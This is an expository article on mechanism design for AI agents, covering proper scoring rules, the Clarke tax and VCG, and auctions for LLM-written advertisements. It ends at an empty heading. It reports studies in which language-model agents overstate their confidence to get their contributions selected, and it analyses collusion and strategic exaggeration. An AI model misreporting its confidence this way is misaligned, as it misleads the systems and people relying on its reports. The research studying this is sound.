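Training can change the confidence a model states. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. The model states a confidence from 0 to 10, which the program converts to a number w between 0 and 1. One part of the reward is proportional to ln(w) if the answer is right and to ln(1 − w) if it is wrong, and the other part is a bonus for a right answer. The model earns these rewards while revising its answers in a debate, so it can also learn how far to trust the confidence that other agents state.

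In the tests, five copies of a model debated for five rounds and then took a plain majority vote. Confidence therefore affected who changed their mind, and had no direct effect on the count. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Benchmark | Majority vote, no debate | Ordinary debate | Debate after confidence training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.0% | 85.0% | 88.2% |
| MMLU | 71.1% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
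| GPQA | 29.0% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.2% | 80.2% | 88.2% |

The largest gains were on GPQA and ARC-Challenge, two sets of science questions not used in training, so the model had not just learned the answers. Qwen-2.5-7B gained less, beating a majority vote by 1.5 percentage points on GPQA and 3.1 on ARC-Challenge.

Some of this improvement could come from the bonus for right answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained another version with the bonus but without the reward for accurate confidence. They compared the two versions in debates that began with a deliberately varied set of answers. The version with the confidence reward did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, though by less than one percentage point in six of them. Training for accurate confidence seems to help, but less than the table alone suggests.

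### Proper scoring rules

The logarithmic reward works because a model gets the highest reward, on average, by reporting the probability it believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The Brier score is also proper, and its arithmetic is simpler. It penalizes the model by the squared difference between its stated confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong.

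Suppose an agent believes that its answer has a 70 percent chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest report has the lowest expected penalty. In general, if the agent believes p and states c, its expected penalty is

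p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The agent can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if c = p.

Squaring is essential because without it the agent would do best to claim certainty. If the penalty were the unsquared difference between c and the outcome, an agent that honestly reported 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42, but it could lower that to 0.30 by reporting 1.0. Voters in large elections do best to give extreme scores for the same reason, since each extra point is worth as much as the one before.

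The Brier score, where lower is better, also measures how accurate a group's confidence is. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Elahi and colleagues found an average score of 0.132 for pairs of models that debated and combined their confidence, compared with 0.154 for a single model. An agent that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

Under a proper scoring rule, an agent that cares only about its score has reason to report its confidence honestly. An agent that cares only about whether the group is right also has reason to be honest, provided the others are honest and the group weights their reports correctly. But an agent may want the group to adopt its own answer, perhaps because its vendor earns a fee each time that happens or because its training rewarded it for winning debates.

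Suppose such an agent values having its answer adopted at 1, and every 0.1 it adds to its stated confidence raises the chance of adoption by 5 percentage points. If it overstates by d, it gains 0.5 × d and incurs an extra Brier penalty of d². It does best with d = 0.25, so an agent whose true confidence is 0.7 will state 0.95. If the designer makes the penalty ten times larger, the best overstatement falls to 0.025. It doesn't fall to zero, because the penalty grows with the square of the overstatement while the gain grows in proportion to it, so a small enough overstatement always benefits the agent. A designer can keep exaggeration small by making the score matter much more to the agent than the group's choice does.

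### Why intensity has no such check

The Brier score compares an agent's stated confidence with whether its answer was right, which others can observe. If an agent reports that option A is worth 8 to it and the group chooses A, no later event shows whether the true value was 8 or 4.

An observer could still check the proportions between an agent's utilities, because they determine which gambles it prefers. A designer could give the agent a reason to report these proportions honestly by offering it several gambles and carrying out the one with the highest expected utility according to its report.

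An agent's choices stay the same if every number it reports for how strongly it cares is multiplied by the same positive number, so even a record of a thousand past decisions can't show whether those numbers are too large. A designer can penalize larger reports more heavily, but can't mark them right or wrong.

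## Automated agents that pay a Clarke tax

A charge can make exaggeration unprofitable even though nobody can check how much an agent cares. *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents* (Ephrati and Rosenschein, 1991) proposed such a charge for software planners that must agree on what to do next. Planners of that period usually negotiated, but under this proposal each planner submits a number for every state of the world the group could bring about. The group moves to the state with the highest total, and any planner whose numbers changed the result pays a tax. Edward Clarke had described this tax in 1971 as a way for people to decide on public goods.

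The first example has five agents and three states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Totals without this agent | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 27 | −33 | 6 | −46, 23, 23 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | −36 | 12 | 24 | 17, −22, 5 | 12 |
| Agent 3 | −9 | 24 | −15 | −10, −34, 44 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | −18 | −15 | 33 | −1, 5, −4 | 9 |
| Agent 5 | 17 | 2 | −19 | −36, −12, 48 | 0 |
| Total | −19 | −10 | 29 | | 21 |

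State 3 wins with 29. Without agent 2, state 1 would have beaten state 3 by 17 to 5. Agent 2's vote therefore leaves the other four agents 12 worse off, so it pays a tax of 12. Agent 4 is also pivotal, because without it state 2 would have beaten state 3 by 5 to −4, so it pays 9.

The tax does not depend on how much an agent bids for the winning state. If agents had to pay what they bid for the winning state, they would underbid. For example, agent 2 could report 0 for state 3 instead of 24. State 3 would still win, with a total of 5, and agent 2 would pay nothing.

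### Why honesty is the best strategy

The Clarke tax is the best-known form of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Let r_i(x) be the number that agent i reports for state x, and let x* be the state with the highest total. Agent i's tax is

t_i = max_x Σ_{j≠i} r_j(x) − Σ_{j≠i} r_j(x*).

The first term is the highest total the other agents could have had without agent i, and the second is the total they get. Now let v_i(x) be the true worth of state x to agent i, and suppose that each unit of tax costs the agent one unit of worth. Its payoff is then

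v_i(x*) − t_i = (v_i(x*) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(x*)) − max_x Σ_{j≠i} r_j(x).

Agent i's report has no effect on the last term, so the agent does best in the state that maximizes the part in parentheses, which is its true worth plus the others' reports. The mechanism chooses the state that maximizes agent i's reported worth plus the others' reports. If agent i reports its true worth, the two sums are the same, so no other report can get it a better result. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for the agent whatever the others report.

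For agent 2, the others' reports put a fixed price on each state:

| If this state wins | Worth to agent 2 | Tax | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | −36 | 0 | −36 |
| State 2 | 12 | 39 | −27 |
| State 3 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

Agent 2 gets the best of the three payoffs by reporting honestly. If it overstates its worth for state 3, that state still wins and the tax is still 12. If it understates that worth, the winner and the tax stay the same unless its reported gap between states 3 and 1 falls below 12. In that case state 1 wins, and agent 2 saves 12 in tax but loses 60 in worth.

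Overbidding can also change the winner. Agent 1 values state 1 at 27 and state 3 at 6, and could make state 1 win by reporting more than 75 for it. But the other agents' total would then fall from 23 to −46, so agent 1 would pay a tax of 69 and end up with −42 instead of 6.

### How a planner works out what a state is worth

The proof takes each agent's worths as given, but a planner starts with a goal and has to derive the worths from it. Ephrati and Rosenschein illustrate this in the blocks world, a standard toy problem in which programs rearrange stacks of blocks. Their example has four blocks (R, G, B and W), four places on a table, and a cost of 1 for every move.

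- Agent 1 wants G in place 3 and W in place 2.
- Agent 2 wants W on top of G, and R on top of W.
- Agent 3 wants W in place 3, with B on top of it.

These goals take two, three and four moves from the starting position, and in the example each goal is worth that number. A planner can compute a state's worth in three ways. The all-or-nothing method gives a state the goal's full value if it satisfies the whole goal, and zero otherwise. The partial satisfaction method gives credit for each condition that holds. The future cost method takes the goal's value and subtracts the number of moves the agent would still need.

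These are the three agents' combined totals for four of the six candidate states. The other two never do better than the winner.

| Method | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | Winner | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | s4 | Agent 3 pays 3 |
| Partial satisfaction | 3.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 6.5 | s4 | Agent 3 pays 1.5 |
| Future cost | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | s3 | None |

State s4 completes agent 3's goal, and s2 completes agent 2's. Under the all-or-nothing method, s4 wins because agent 3's goal has the highest value, and agent 3 pays a tax of 3, the value that agent 2 loses. Counting partial satisfaction halves the tax to 1.5. Because s4 also meets one condition of each of the other goals, s2 would have beaten it by only 4 to 2.5 without agent 3.

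Under future cost, the agents' votes select s3, where W stands on G in place 3 with nothing on top of W. Each agent is then one move away from its goal. No agent pays the tax, because s3 would still tie for first if any one agent had not voted.

Future cost is the best of the three methods, since partial credit can reward a step in the wrong direction. Under partial credit, agent 2 gives s1 half the value of its goal because R is on W. But agent 2 also needs W on G, and it would have to take R off again to move W there. A builder can't detect this problem from the tax, because an agent that uses a poor method still does best by reporting its numbers honestly.

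The example also assumes a common unit by measuring all worths in moves. This makes them easy to add up, but agent 3's goal counts for twice as much as agent 1's only because it takes twice as many moves, even though a goal can take a lot of work without being important.

### Honesty before and after the vote

A separate program generates the list of states from the agents' declared goals by looking for the largest sets of goal conditions that can all hold at once. To save effort, it can drop a state if another meets the same conditions and more. With partial satisfaction, this removes s3 in favour of s2, although s3 would have been chosen under future cost.

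Ephrati and Rosenschein show that if this program chose the best state itself, without a vote, agents would have a reason to lie about their goals. If agent 1 adds to its stated goals two conditions that already hold in s1, G on B and R on W, the program picks s1. Agent 1 then achieves all its real goals and pays no tax.

Dividing up the work afterwards creates a similar problem. If the agents who benefit most had to make most of the moves, which seems fair, an agent could do less work by declaring a goal far from the likely result. Each agent's share must therefore be fixed in advance, for example by splitting the moves equally. The tax discourages lying only in the vote, so any other step that relies on what agents say needs its own safeguard.

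### Why the voters can't have the money back

The tax leaves the group worse off than it needs to be. In the first example, state 3 is worth 29 to the five agents together, but they pay 21 of that in tax. Sharing the money out among them doesn't work, and Ephrati and Rosenschein use the blocks world to show why.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's true worths | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
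| Agent 1's false report | 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total if all are honest | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Total with the false report | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

With honest reports, s3 wins and there is no tax to share. If agent 1 understates how much it values s3 and overstates how much it values s1, s2 and s4 tie for first place. Suppose s2 wins the tie. Agents 2 and 3 are each pivotal, because removing either one would have made s1 win, so each pays 2. Agent 1 gets s2, which is worth 0 to it, instead of s3, which is worth 1, but it also receives a third of the total tax of 4, or 1.33. It therefore gains 0.33 by lying.

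The proof that agents report honestly requires that the last term of an agent's payoff not depend on its own report, but a share of other agents' taxes does depend on it. A designer can safely give an agent a refund computed only from the other agents' reports, so Ephrati and Rosenschein's conclusion that the tax must be wasted as far as the voters are concerned is slightly too strong. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) describes a line of research that returns part of the money in this way.

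Returning all of it is impossible in general. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that no strategy-proof mechanism can always choose the option with the highest total and always have payments that add up to zero. Their proof builds on an earlier result, which *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) summarizes: any strategy-proof mechanism that always chooses the highest total must be a Groves mechanism. Its payment for agent i has the form

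h_i − Σ_{j≠i} r_j(x*),

where h_i is any amount that depends only on the other agents' reports. The Clarke tax is one choice of h_i.

A case with two agents shows why such payments can't always balance. The agents decide whether to run a job, which each of them values at either 1 or −1, and not running it is worth 0 to both. Let W(r₁, r₂) be the highest total for reports r₁ and r₂. The two payments add up to zero only if

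W(r₁, r₂) = h₁(r₂) + h₂(r₁).

If this held for all reports, then W(1, 1) + W(−1, −1) would equal W(1, −1) + W(−1, 1), because both sides would be the sum of the same four terms. But the left side is 2 + 0 and the right side is 0 + 0.

### Paying agents outside the group

Ephrati and Rosenschein's remedy is to divide the agents into separate voting groups and have each group pay its taxes to agents in the others. The money then stays among the agents, and no voter can increase its share by misreporting its preferences. This works if the agents outside a group don't care what that group decides.

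Often the agents who would receive the tax also care about the outcome. In a second blocks-world example, Ephrati and Rosenschein group six agents by shared interests in several ways. Grouping agents whose goals include the same blocks gives three groups, and grouping those whose plans share moves gives two. When the grouping also considers whether one agent's moves could interfere with another's, all six agents fall into a single group, so nobody is left to receive the tax.

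Nath and Sandholm prove that a mechanism needs something like an outsider if it is strategy-proof, uses no chance, treats all options alike and always balances the budget. Every such mechanism has at least one agent, which they call a sink, whose report is ignored in choosing the option and who receives the others' payments.

If agent 3 or agent 5 were the sink in the first example, state 3 would still win. If agent 2 were the sink, state 1 would win, and the total worth to the five agents would be 48 lower. The designer has to choose the sink before seeing any reports, so can't rule this out. But the group's loss from ignoring one agent is never larger than the gap between how much that agent values its best and worst options. If n agents have similar gaps, the worst-case loss per agent is therefore proportional to 1/n. In tests with data from two real applications, choosing the sink at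 random did 5 to 100 times better than the worst case.

Paying the tax to outsiders also works only if they have no ties to the voters. A company that owns an agent in the group and 40 percent of the possible recipients outside it can expect to get back 40 percent of whatever its agent pays, plus a share of the taxes its agent causes others to pay.

### Balancing the budget with shared beliefs

A designer who accepts a weaker guarantee of honesty can avoid both waste and sinks. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet do this by using the agents' beliefs about one another. The other agents pay each agent the average benefit that its report brings them, calculated from those beliefs before anyone knows what the others report.

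Suppose two agents must decide whether to run a job, and each values it at 2 or −1 with equal probability. The job runs if the reported values add up to more than zero. An agent that reports 2 ensures that the job runs, which is worth 0.5 to the other agent on average. If it reports −1, the job runs only when the other agent reports 2, which is worth 1 to the other on average. The mechanism therefore pays an agent 0.5 for reporting 2 and 1 for reporting −1. These are its expected payoffs, before it pays the amount due to the other agent:

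| True value | If it reports 2 | If it reports −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| −1 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 |

Honesty is better in both rows, and the payments balance because each agent pays exactly what the other receives.

The guarantee depends on what the agents believe. Suppose agent 1 values the job at 2 and learns that agent 2 also values it at 2. Agent 1 should then report −1, because the job will still run and agent 1 will receive 1 instead of 0.5. Under the Clarke tax, agent 1 would gain nothing from knowing agent 2's value.

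Agents may also prefer to stay out. One that values the job at −1 expects 0.5 from the table but owes the other agent 0.75 on average, so it loses 0.25 on average by taking part. A designer who can require agents to take part, and can estimate the probabilities from records of many similar votes, could reasonably accept these limits. Neither condition is likely to hold for agents from different companies that meet once.

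### Agents that collude

The proof shows that no agent can gain by lying alone, but two agents that lie together can. Suppose two agents each value option A at 10, and the rest of the group values option B at 50 in total.

| Reports for A | Winner | Tax on each of the two | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 100 and 10 | A | 40 and 0 | −30 and 10 |
| 100 and 100 | A | 0 | 10 |

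When both report 100, A wins by 200 to 50. If either agent were removed, A would still win by 100 to 50, so neither is pivotal and neither pays the tax. The group gives up 50 to gain 20 and collects no tax.

The agreement needs no enforcement. If one partner reports 100, the other gets A for free whatever it reports, so it gains nothing by going back to its true report of 10. But it also loses nothing by doing so, and its partner would then have to pay 40.

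Ephrati and Rosenschein list manipulation by coalitions as an unsolved problem. It is serious for software because one owner can run many copies of an agent. An owner who values A at 20 can enter two agents that each report 100, without negotiating with anyone. A designer can limit this by controlling who may register an agent. The designer can also remove the gain by charging owners for the joint effect of all their agents, but only if it is known which agents belong to which owner.

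### What a payment measures

This mechanism uses a common currency instead of comparing agents' utilities directly. An agent that reports 24 for a state is stating how much it would pay for that state. Doubling the agent's internal utilities doubles the value it places on both the state and a dollar, so the price it would pay stays the same. Using money therefore removes the arbitrary multiplier that caused problems when agents simply added up their utilities.

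An agent's bid still depends on how much money its owner has. Suppose two agents want the same hour on a shared machine, and losing it would delay each owner's work by a day. One owner would pay $500 to avoid the delay, and the other, who has a much smaller budget, would pay $50. The first agent gets the hour and pays $50. It would take more than ten agents like the second, bidding together, to outbid it. Robbins's objection applies here too, since the two bids do not show which owner the delay would hurt more.

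A software agent reports the worths, but its owner pays the tax. The proof assumes that the agent gives one unit of tax exactly as much weight as one unit of lost worth. The builder has to program or train the agent to do this, and may get it wrong. Suppose agent 1 in the first example gives its owner's money only a tenth of the proper weight. Its best strategy is then to multiply all its worths by ten and report 270, −330 and 60. State 1 wins, and the owner pays 69 for an improvement worth 21. If an agent gives its owner's money no weight, the tax doesn't limit how much it exaggerates.

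An agent also needs stable preferences, or it has no true valuation to report. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out that a language model may value the same outcomes differently under different prompts.

Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest keeping a record of debts instead of using money. A taxed planner would later work off its debt by acting toward other agents' goals. The tax would then take up the agent's own time, which it already considers when it plans. They leave open how to stop an agent from moving from group to group without ever working off its debts.

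### The charge among language models

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clarke charge to language models that compete to have their contributions selected. Each of six agents states how likely its contribution is to be relevant, and the system forwards the two contributions with the highest stated probabilities. An agent that gains from being selected has a reason to overstate its probability.

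Zhou and colleagues' mechanism first subtracts whatever the agent gains from selection. It then charges the agent for displacing others, credits it if an audit finds its contribution relevant, and adds a Brier score for accurate confidence. These amounts must all be in the same unit. Zhou and colleagues assume they are and that the system knows exactly what selection is worth to each agent.

The models exaggerated their confidence when doing so could get them selected. With selection as the only reward, their stated confidence rose by 0.218 on average compared with a neutral request, and 95.8 percent of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Adding a Brier score to the reward reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 percent still crossed. Near the cutoff, a small overstatement brings a large gain and a tiny penalty.

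In another test, the agents could look up the expected payoff of every possible report before choosing one.

| Rule | Average distance from the agent's own belief | Reports that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Gain from selection subtracted, plus Brier score | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| The same, plus Clarke charge and audit credit | 0.014 | 0.8% |

Most of the improvement came from subtracting the gain. Adding the Clarke charge reduced crossings a little further, but it also lowered the share of cases in which the system selected the same agents as it would have under honest reports, from 92.5 to 85.5 percent. The test is also easy, because an agent that can see all the payoffs only has to pick the largest. It is therefore weak evidence about agents that must work out their own interests.

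### Points, privacy and central counting

The Clarke tax requires agents to tell whoever counts the votes how much each option is worth to them. Ephrati and Rosenschein spent several years trying to reduce this disclosure. In *Reaching Agreement through Partial Revelation of Preferences* (1992), they looked for ways to reach the best choice while agents kept some of their preferences secret. *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* (1993) replaces the central counter with schemes that spread the counting among the agents, which removes a bottleneck and means fewer agents learn how any one of them voted. *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems* (1996) also removes the need to list every option before the vote.

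Some privacy is possible because the tax formula uses only totals. To calculate agent 2's tax in the first example, the counter needs the others' totals (17, −22 and 5), but not what each agent contributed to them.

Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System* (1994), applied the tax to office calendars and replaced money with points. Every user regularly receives the same number of points and can't trade them. No report may exceed the number of points a user has left. In one example, three users have to choose a time for a meeting:

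| | Morning | Midday | Evening | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| User 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| User 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 5 | |

Midday wins. User 3 could get the morning slot by reporting 0 for midday, but would then pay 5 points for a slot worth 7, for a net gain of 2 instead of the 3 from reporting honestly. The system deletes the points it collects and gives every user the same number of new ones, so nobody profits from another user's tax.

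Equal allowances prevent rich owners from buying influence, but they weaken the proof. The proof requires a point of tax to equal a point of convenience, but a point is worth only what it can achieve in later votes. A user with no more meetings to schedule can therefore spend every remaining point on a slight preference.

The mechanism in the same paper also lets a designer give some users, such as managers, more influence. If a user's reports count double, honesty remains the best strategy as long as the user pays only half of the resulting tax. With double weight, agent 2 in the first example would pay 6 instead of 12. A designer could use such weights to offset differences in wealth, but would have to decide what they should be, because the mechanism works equally well with any positive weights.

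More privacy also weakened the incentive to be honest. In the basic system the scheduler sees every calendar, so nobody can pretend to be busy. Ephrati and colleagues describe a version in which users keep their calendars private and the scheduler gives them a signed receipt for each meeting it books. The group considers every slot that at least one participant lists as free, and a user can rule out a slot only by showing a receipt for it. Hiding a free hour therefore achieves nothing if somebody else lists it. But honesty is the best choice in this version only when the others are honest too, because if everyone who is free early on Monday leaves that hour out, the group never votes on it.

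## Auctions in which models bid over a shared text

The Clarke tax requires each agent to assign a number to every option. That is impossible when the agents are writing a text together, such as one advertisement for two companies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and parts of words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten items.

Two auctions for language models get around this. The token auction sells influence over a text one word at a time. MOSAIC has a model write a few complete texts and sells influence over which of them the reader sees. Both are mainly meant for advertising, and much of the later work builds on them. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) treats the token auction as one of three lines of work on mechanisms for language models since 2023.

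### The token auction

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and a program draws one at random. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, let several advertisers share this process. Each advertiser has its own model and submits a single bid. Every step then goes as follows:

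1. Each advertiser's model gives its probabilities for the next token.
2. An aggregation function mixes these into one set of probabilities, with more weight on higher bids.
3. The program draws the next token from the mixture.
4. Each advertiser pays an amount that depends on the bids, the probabilities and the token drawn.

The simplest aggregation function averages the models' probabilities, weighted by the bids. Suppose an airline and a resort share an advertisement for Hawaii, and the next token is either "Fly" or "Stay". The airline's model gives "Fly" a probability of 80 percent, and the resort's model gives it 20 percent. Each advertiser bids either 1 or 3.

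| Airline's bid | Resort's bid | Chance of "Fly" | Airline pays on average | Resort pays on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 1 | 65% | 0.382 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 3 | 35% | 0.068 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 0.348 | 0.348 |

Only the ratio of the bids affects the text. If both advertisers triple their bids, the mixture stays the same and both pay three times as much.

The payments are modeled on a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. To apply this to a random draw, the program first picks a number between 0 and 1. It writes "Stay" if the chance of "Stay" is above that number, and "Fly" otherwise. When the resort bids 1, the chance of "Stay" is 80 percent if the airline bids 0, 50 percent if it bids 1, and 35 percent if it bids 3.

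| Number picked | Lowest airline bid that gets "Fly" | Result if the airline bids 1 | Result if the airline bids 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | "Fly", pays 0 | "Fly", pays 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | "Fly", pays 0.5 | "Fly", pays 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | "Stay", pays 0 | "Fly", pays 2 |
| 0.1 | None | "Stay", pays 0 | "Stay", pays 0 |

The airline therefore pays only when its bid changed the token. Averaged over all the numbers the program might pick, its payment for a bid of b is

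∫₀ᵇ (q(b) − q(x)) dx,

where q(x) is the chance of "Fly" when the airline bids x.

Under this rule, an advertiser does best by bidding what the token is worth to it. If "Fly" is worth 1 to the airline, bidding 1 leaves it with 0.50 − 0.116 = 0.384 on average, while bidding 3 leaves it with 0.268. If "Fly" is worth 3, bidding 3 leaves it with 1.568 on average, while bidding 1 leaves it with 1.384.

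### Why a higher bid must never hurt

The payment rule works only if the token switches from "Stay" to "Fly" at a single point as the airline's bid rises. If an even higher bid could switch it back, there would be no clear price to charge. Dütting and colleagues therefore require monotone aggregation, which means that when an agent raises its bid and the others keep theirs, the agent gets a mixture it likes at least as much as before.

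These auctions rely on very few assumptions about an agent's preferences. An agent prefers one mixture to another if, for every token, the first mixture's probability is at least as close to the one the agent's own model gives, and both mixtures are off in the same direction. For example, an agent whose model gives two tokens 60 and 40 percent prefers 70 and 30 to 80 and 20. The definition doesn't determine whether it prefers 50 and 50 to 80 and 20, because those are off in opposite directions.

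Dütting and colleagues also show that two weaker conditions lead to the same requirement:

- An agent pays more for one bid than for another exactly when it gets a better mixture.
- If one bid gets an agent a better mixture than another bid against some set of rival bids, it never gets a worse one against any other set.

Any auction that meets both conditions is equivalent to one with monotone aggregation, because the designer can relabel each agent's bids in order of how good their results are. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a collection of case studies in AI-assisted research, points out that the proof relied on an unstated smoothness assumption about the aggregation function.

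### Two ways to average

Dütting and colleagues derive two aggregation functions from the ways developers train language models. Both minimize the total distance, weighted by the bids, between the mixture and each agent's own probabilities. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Its value depends on which set comes first, so each order gives a different function.

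| | Linear rule | Log-linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it averages | The probabilities | The logarithms of the probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Equivalent training | One model trained on all the agents' data, weighted by bids | One model trained on the average of the agents' reward functions, weighted by bids |
| Monotone | Yes | No |

The log-linear rule fails with three tokens. Suppose one agent's model gives them 50, 40 and 10 percent, and the other's gives them 50, 10 and 40. With equal bids, the log-linear mixture is 56, 22 and 22 percent. Both agents want 50 percent for the first token, and would get it if either bid nothing. An agent that raises its bid from zero to match the other's therefore brings the second and third tokens closer to what it wants but moves the first further away.

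The log-linear rule's failure is mild. A higher bid never makes the result worse for an agent that judges a mixture by its KL divergence from the agent's own probabilities, taken in the order the rule uses. But second-price payments require the stricter condition, so they work only with the linear rule.

The two rules also treat strong objections differently. If one model gives a brand name a probability of 50 percent and a rival's model gives it 0.01 percent, equal bids produce 25 percent under the linear rule and about 0.7 percent, before rescaling, under the log-linear rule. This may explain why, in demonstrations using a modified version of Google's Bard, the log-linear rule combined two brands in one advertisement over a narrower range of bids. Under the linear rule, advertisements for the fictitious Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort mentioned both brands when the airline made between 40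 and 75 percent of the total bid. Under the log-linear rule, they did so only at 45 and 50 percent.

When the resort competed with a Gamma Hotel, the linear rule sometimes mixed up the names and advertised a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", which neither bidder owned. It also advertised the Gamma Hotel when the resort's bid was 60 percent of the total. The results include only one sentence for each split of the bids, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how well it works.

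### Misreporting the model

The auction assumes that advertisers can choose their bids but can't misreport their models. Dütting and colleagues consider it implausible that an agent could usefully distort its probabilities. In the example, though, the airline can do so easily. If both advertisers bid 1 and the airline submits a model that gives "Fly" 100 percent, the chance of "Fly" rises from 50 to 60 percent and the airline pays 0.155. With its true model, it would have to bid 2 and pay 0.259 for the same result. Feffer and colleagues found the same kind of exaggeration in averages of moral preferences.

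Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) make the same criticism in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* and add two others. An advertiser pays more when the text is longer. It may also pay for most of a sentence about cheap flights and then lose the token that names the company, because bidding on single tokens gives it no way to express that the rest of the sentence is worthless without the name.

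### Why an approximate Clarke tax fails

Soumalias and colleagues instead ask advertisers to value complete replies. A VCG mechanism such as the Clarke tax, the obvious way to charge them, is proven to make honesty the best strategy only when the mechanism always chooses the reply with the highest total reported value. No program can find the best of all possible texts, and choosing one that is merely good can give advertisers a reason to lie.

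Suppose a program starts at text 1 and moves on to the next text only if that one has a higher total.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's true worths | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 2's worths | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total if both are honest | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Total if agent 1 reports 6 for text 2 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

If the agents report honestly, the search stops at text 1, and agent 1 gets 4 and pays no tax. If agent 1 instead reports 6 for text 2, the search continues to text 3. Agent 1 then gets 10 and pays a tax of 2, which leaves it with 8.

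This lie also helps the group, since text 3 has the highest true total. When only one agent lies, a lie that helps that agent always helps the group too, because the tax ties the agent's payoff to the total. But to lie well, an agent has to guess how the search works and what the others will report. If several agents guess wrongly at once, the search uses values that no agent actually holds.

### How MOSAIC chooses a reply

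MOSAIC starts from a reference model, which would answer the user's question without advertising. The platform wants replies that advertisers value but that stay close to what this model would write. It maximizes

(advertisers' total expected reward) − τ × (KL divergence from the reference model),

where a larger τ gives more weight to the reference model. In the ideal solution, each reply's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(total reward/τ). If τ is 1, a total reward of 2 therefore makes a reply 7.4 times as likely, relative to a reply with no reward. If τ is 2, it makes it only 2.7 times as likely.

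Nobody can calculate this for every possible reply, so MOSAIC approximates it with a sample:

1. A model writes a number of candidate replies, usually with a short description of each advertiser in its prompt.
2. Each advertiser reports its reward for each candidate.
3. Each candidate gets a weight of e^(total reward/τ), times its probability under the reference model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it.
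4. The program draws one candidate at random, in proportion to the weights.

The division in step 3 corrects for the prompt's effect on how likely each reply is. If the descriptions make a reply ten times as likely as it is under the reference model, step 3 divides its weight by ten. As the number of candidates grows, the result approaches the ideal solution.

### Payments that make honesty optimal

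An advertiser pays its expected reward, according to its own report, minus

τ × ln(Σ (chance of the reply without this advertiser) × e^(reported reward/τ)),

where the sum runs over all candidates. Suppose τ is 1, a single advertiser takes part, and there are two candidates. Reply A mentions its brand and is worth 2 to it, and reply B is worth 0. Without the advertiser, A would have a 20 percent chance.

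| Reported reward for A | Chance of A | Payment | True reward minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| 2 (honest) | 65% | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 93% | 1.27 | 0.60 |

As the advertiser raises its reported reward, it pays for each small increase in the chance of A an amount equal to that increase times the reward reported at that point. It pays less than 2 per unit of added probability until its report reaches 2, and more than 2 after that. The formula comes from a general 1987 result by the economist Jean-Charles Rochet, who showed which ways of choosing an outcome can be paired with payments that make truthful reporting optimal.

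Advertisers still do best by reporting honestly with any number of candidates, even if all the candidates are far from the ideal reply. Their reports change only the weights on a fixed list, and MOSAIC finds the best weights for that list exactly. The payment is the Clarke tax for this smaller problem, with the reference model treated as another participant whose preferences are fixed.

The list of candidates is open to manipulation because advertisers supply the descriptions that go into the prompt, and the proof covers only what they report once the candidates exist. An advertiser could gain from a description that leads the model to write more about its brand. Soumalias and colleagues want descriptions to be factual and easy to verify. They compare writing them to search engine optimization, which suggests that advertisers would put effort into it.

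### Results for MOSAIC

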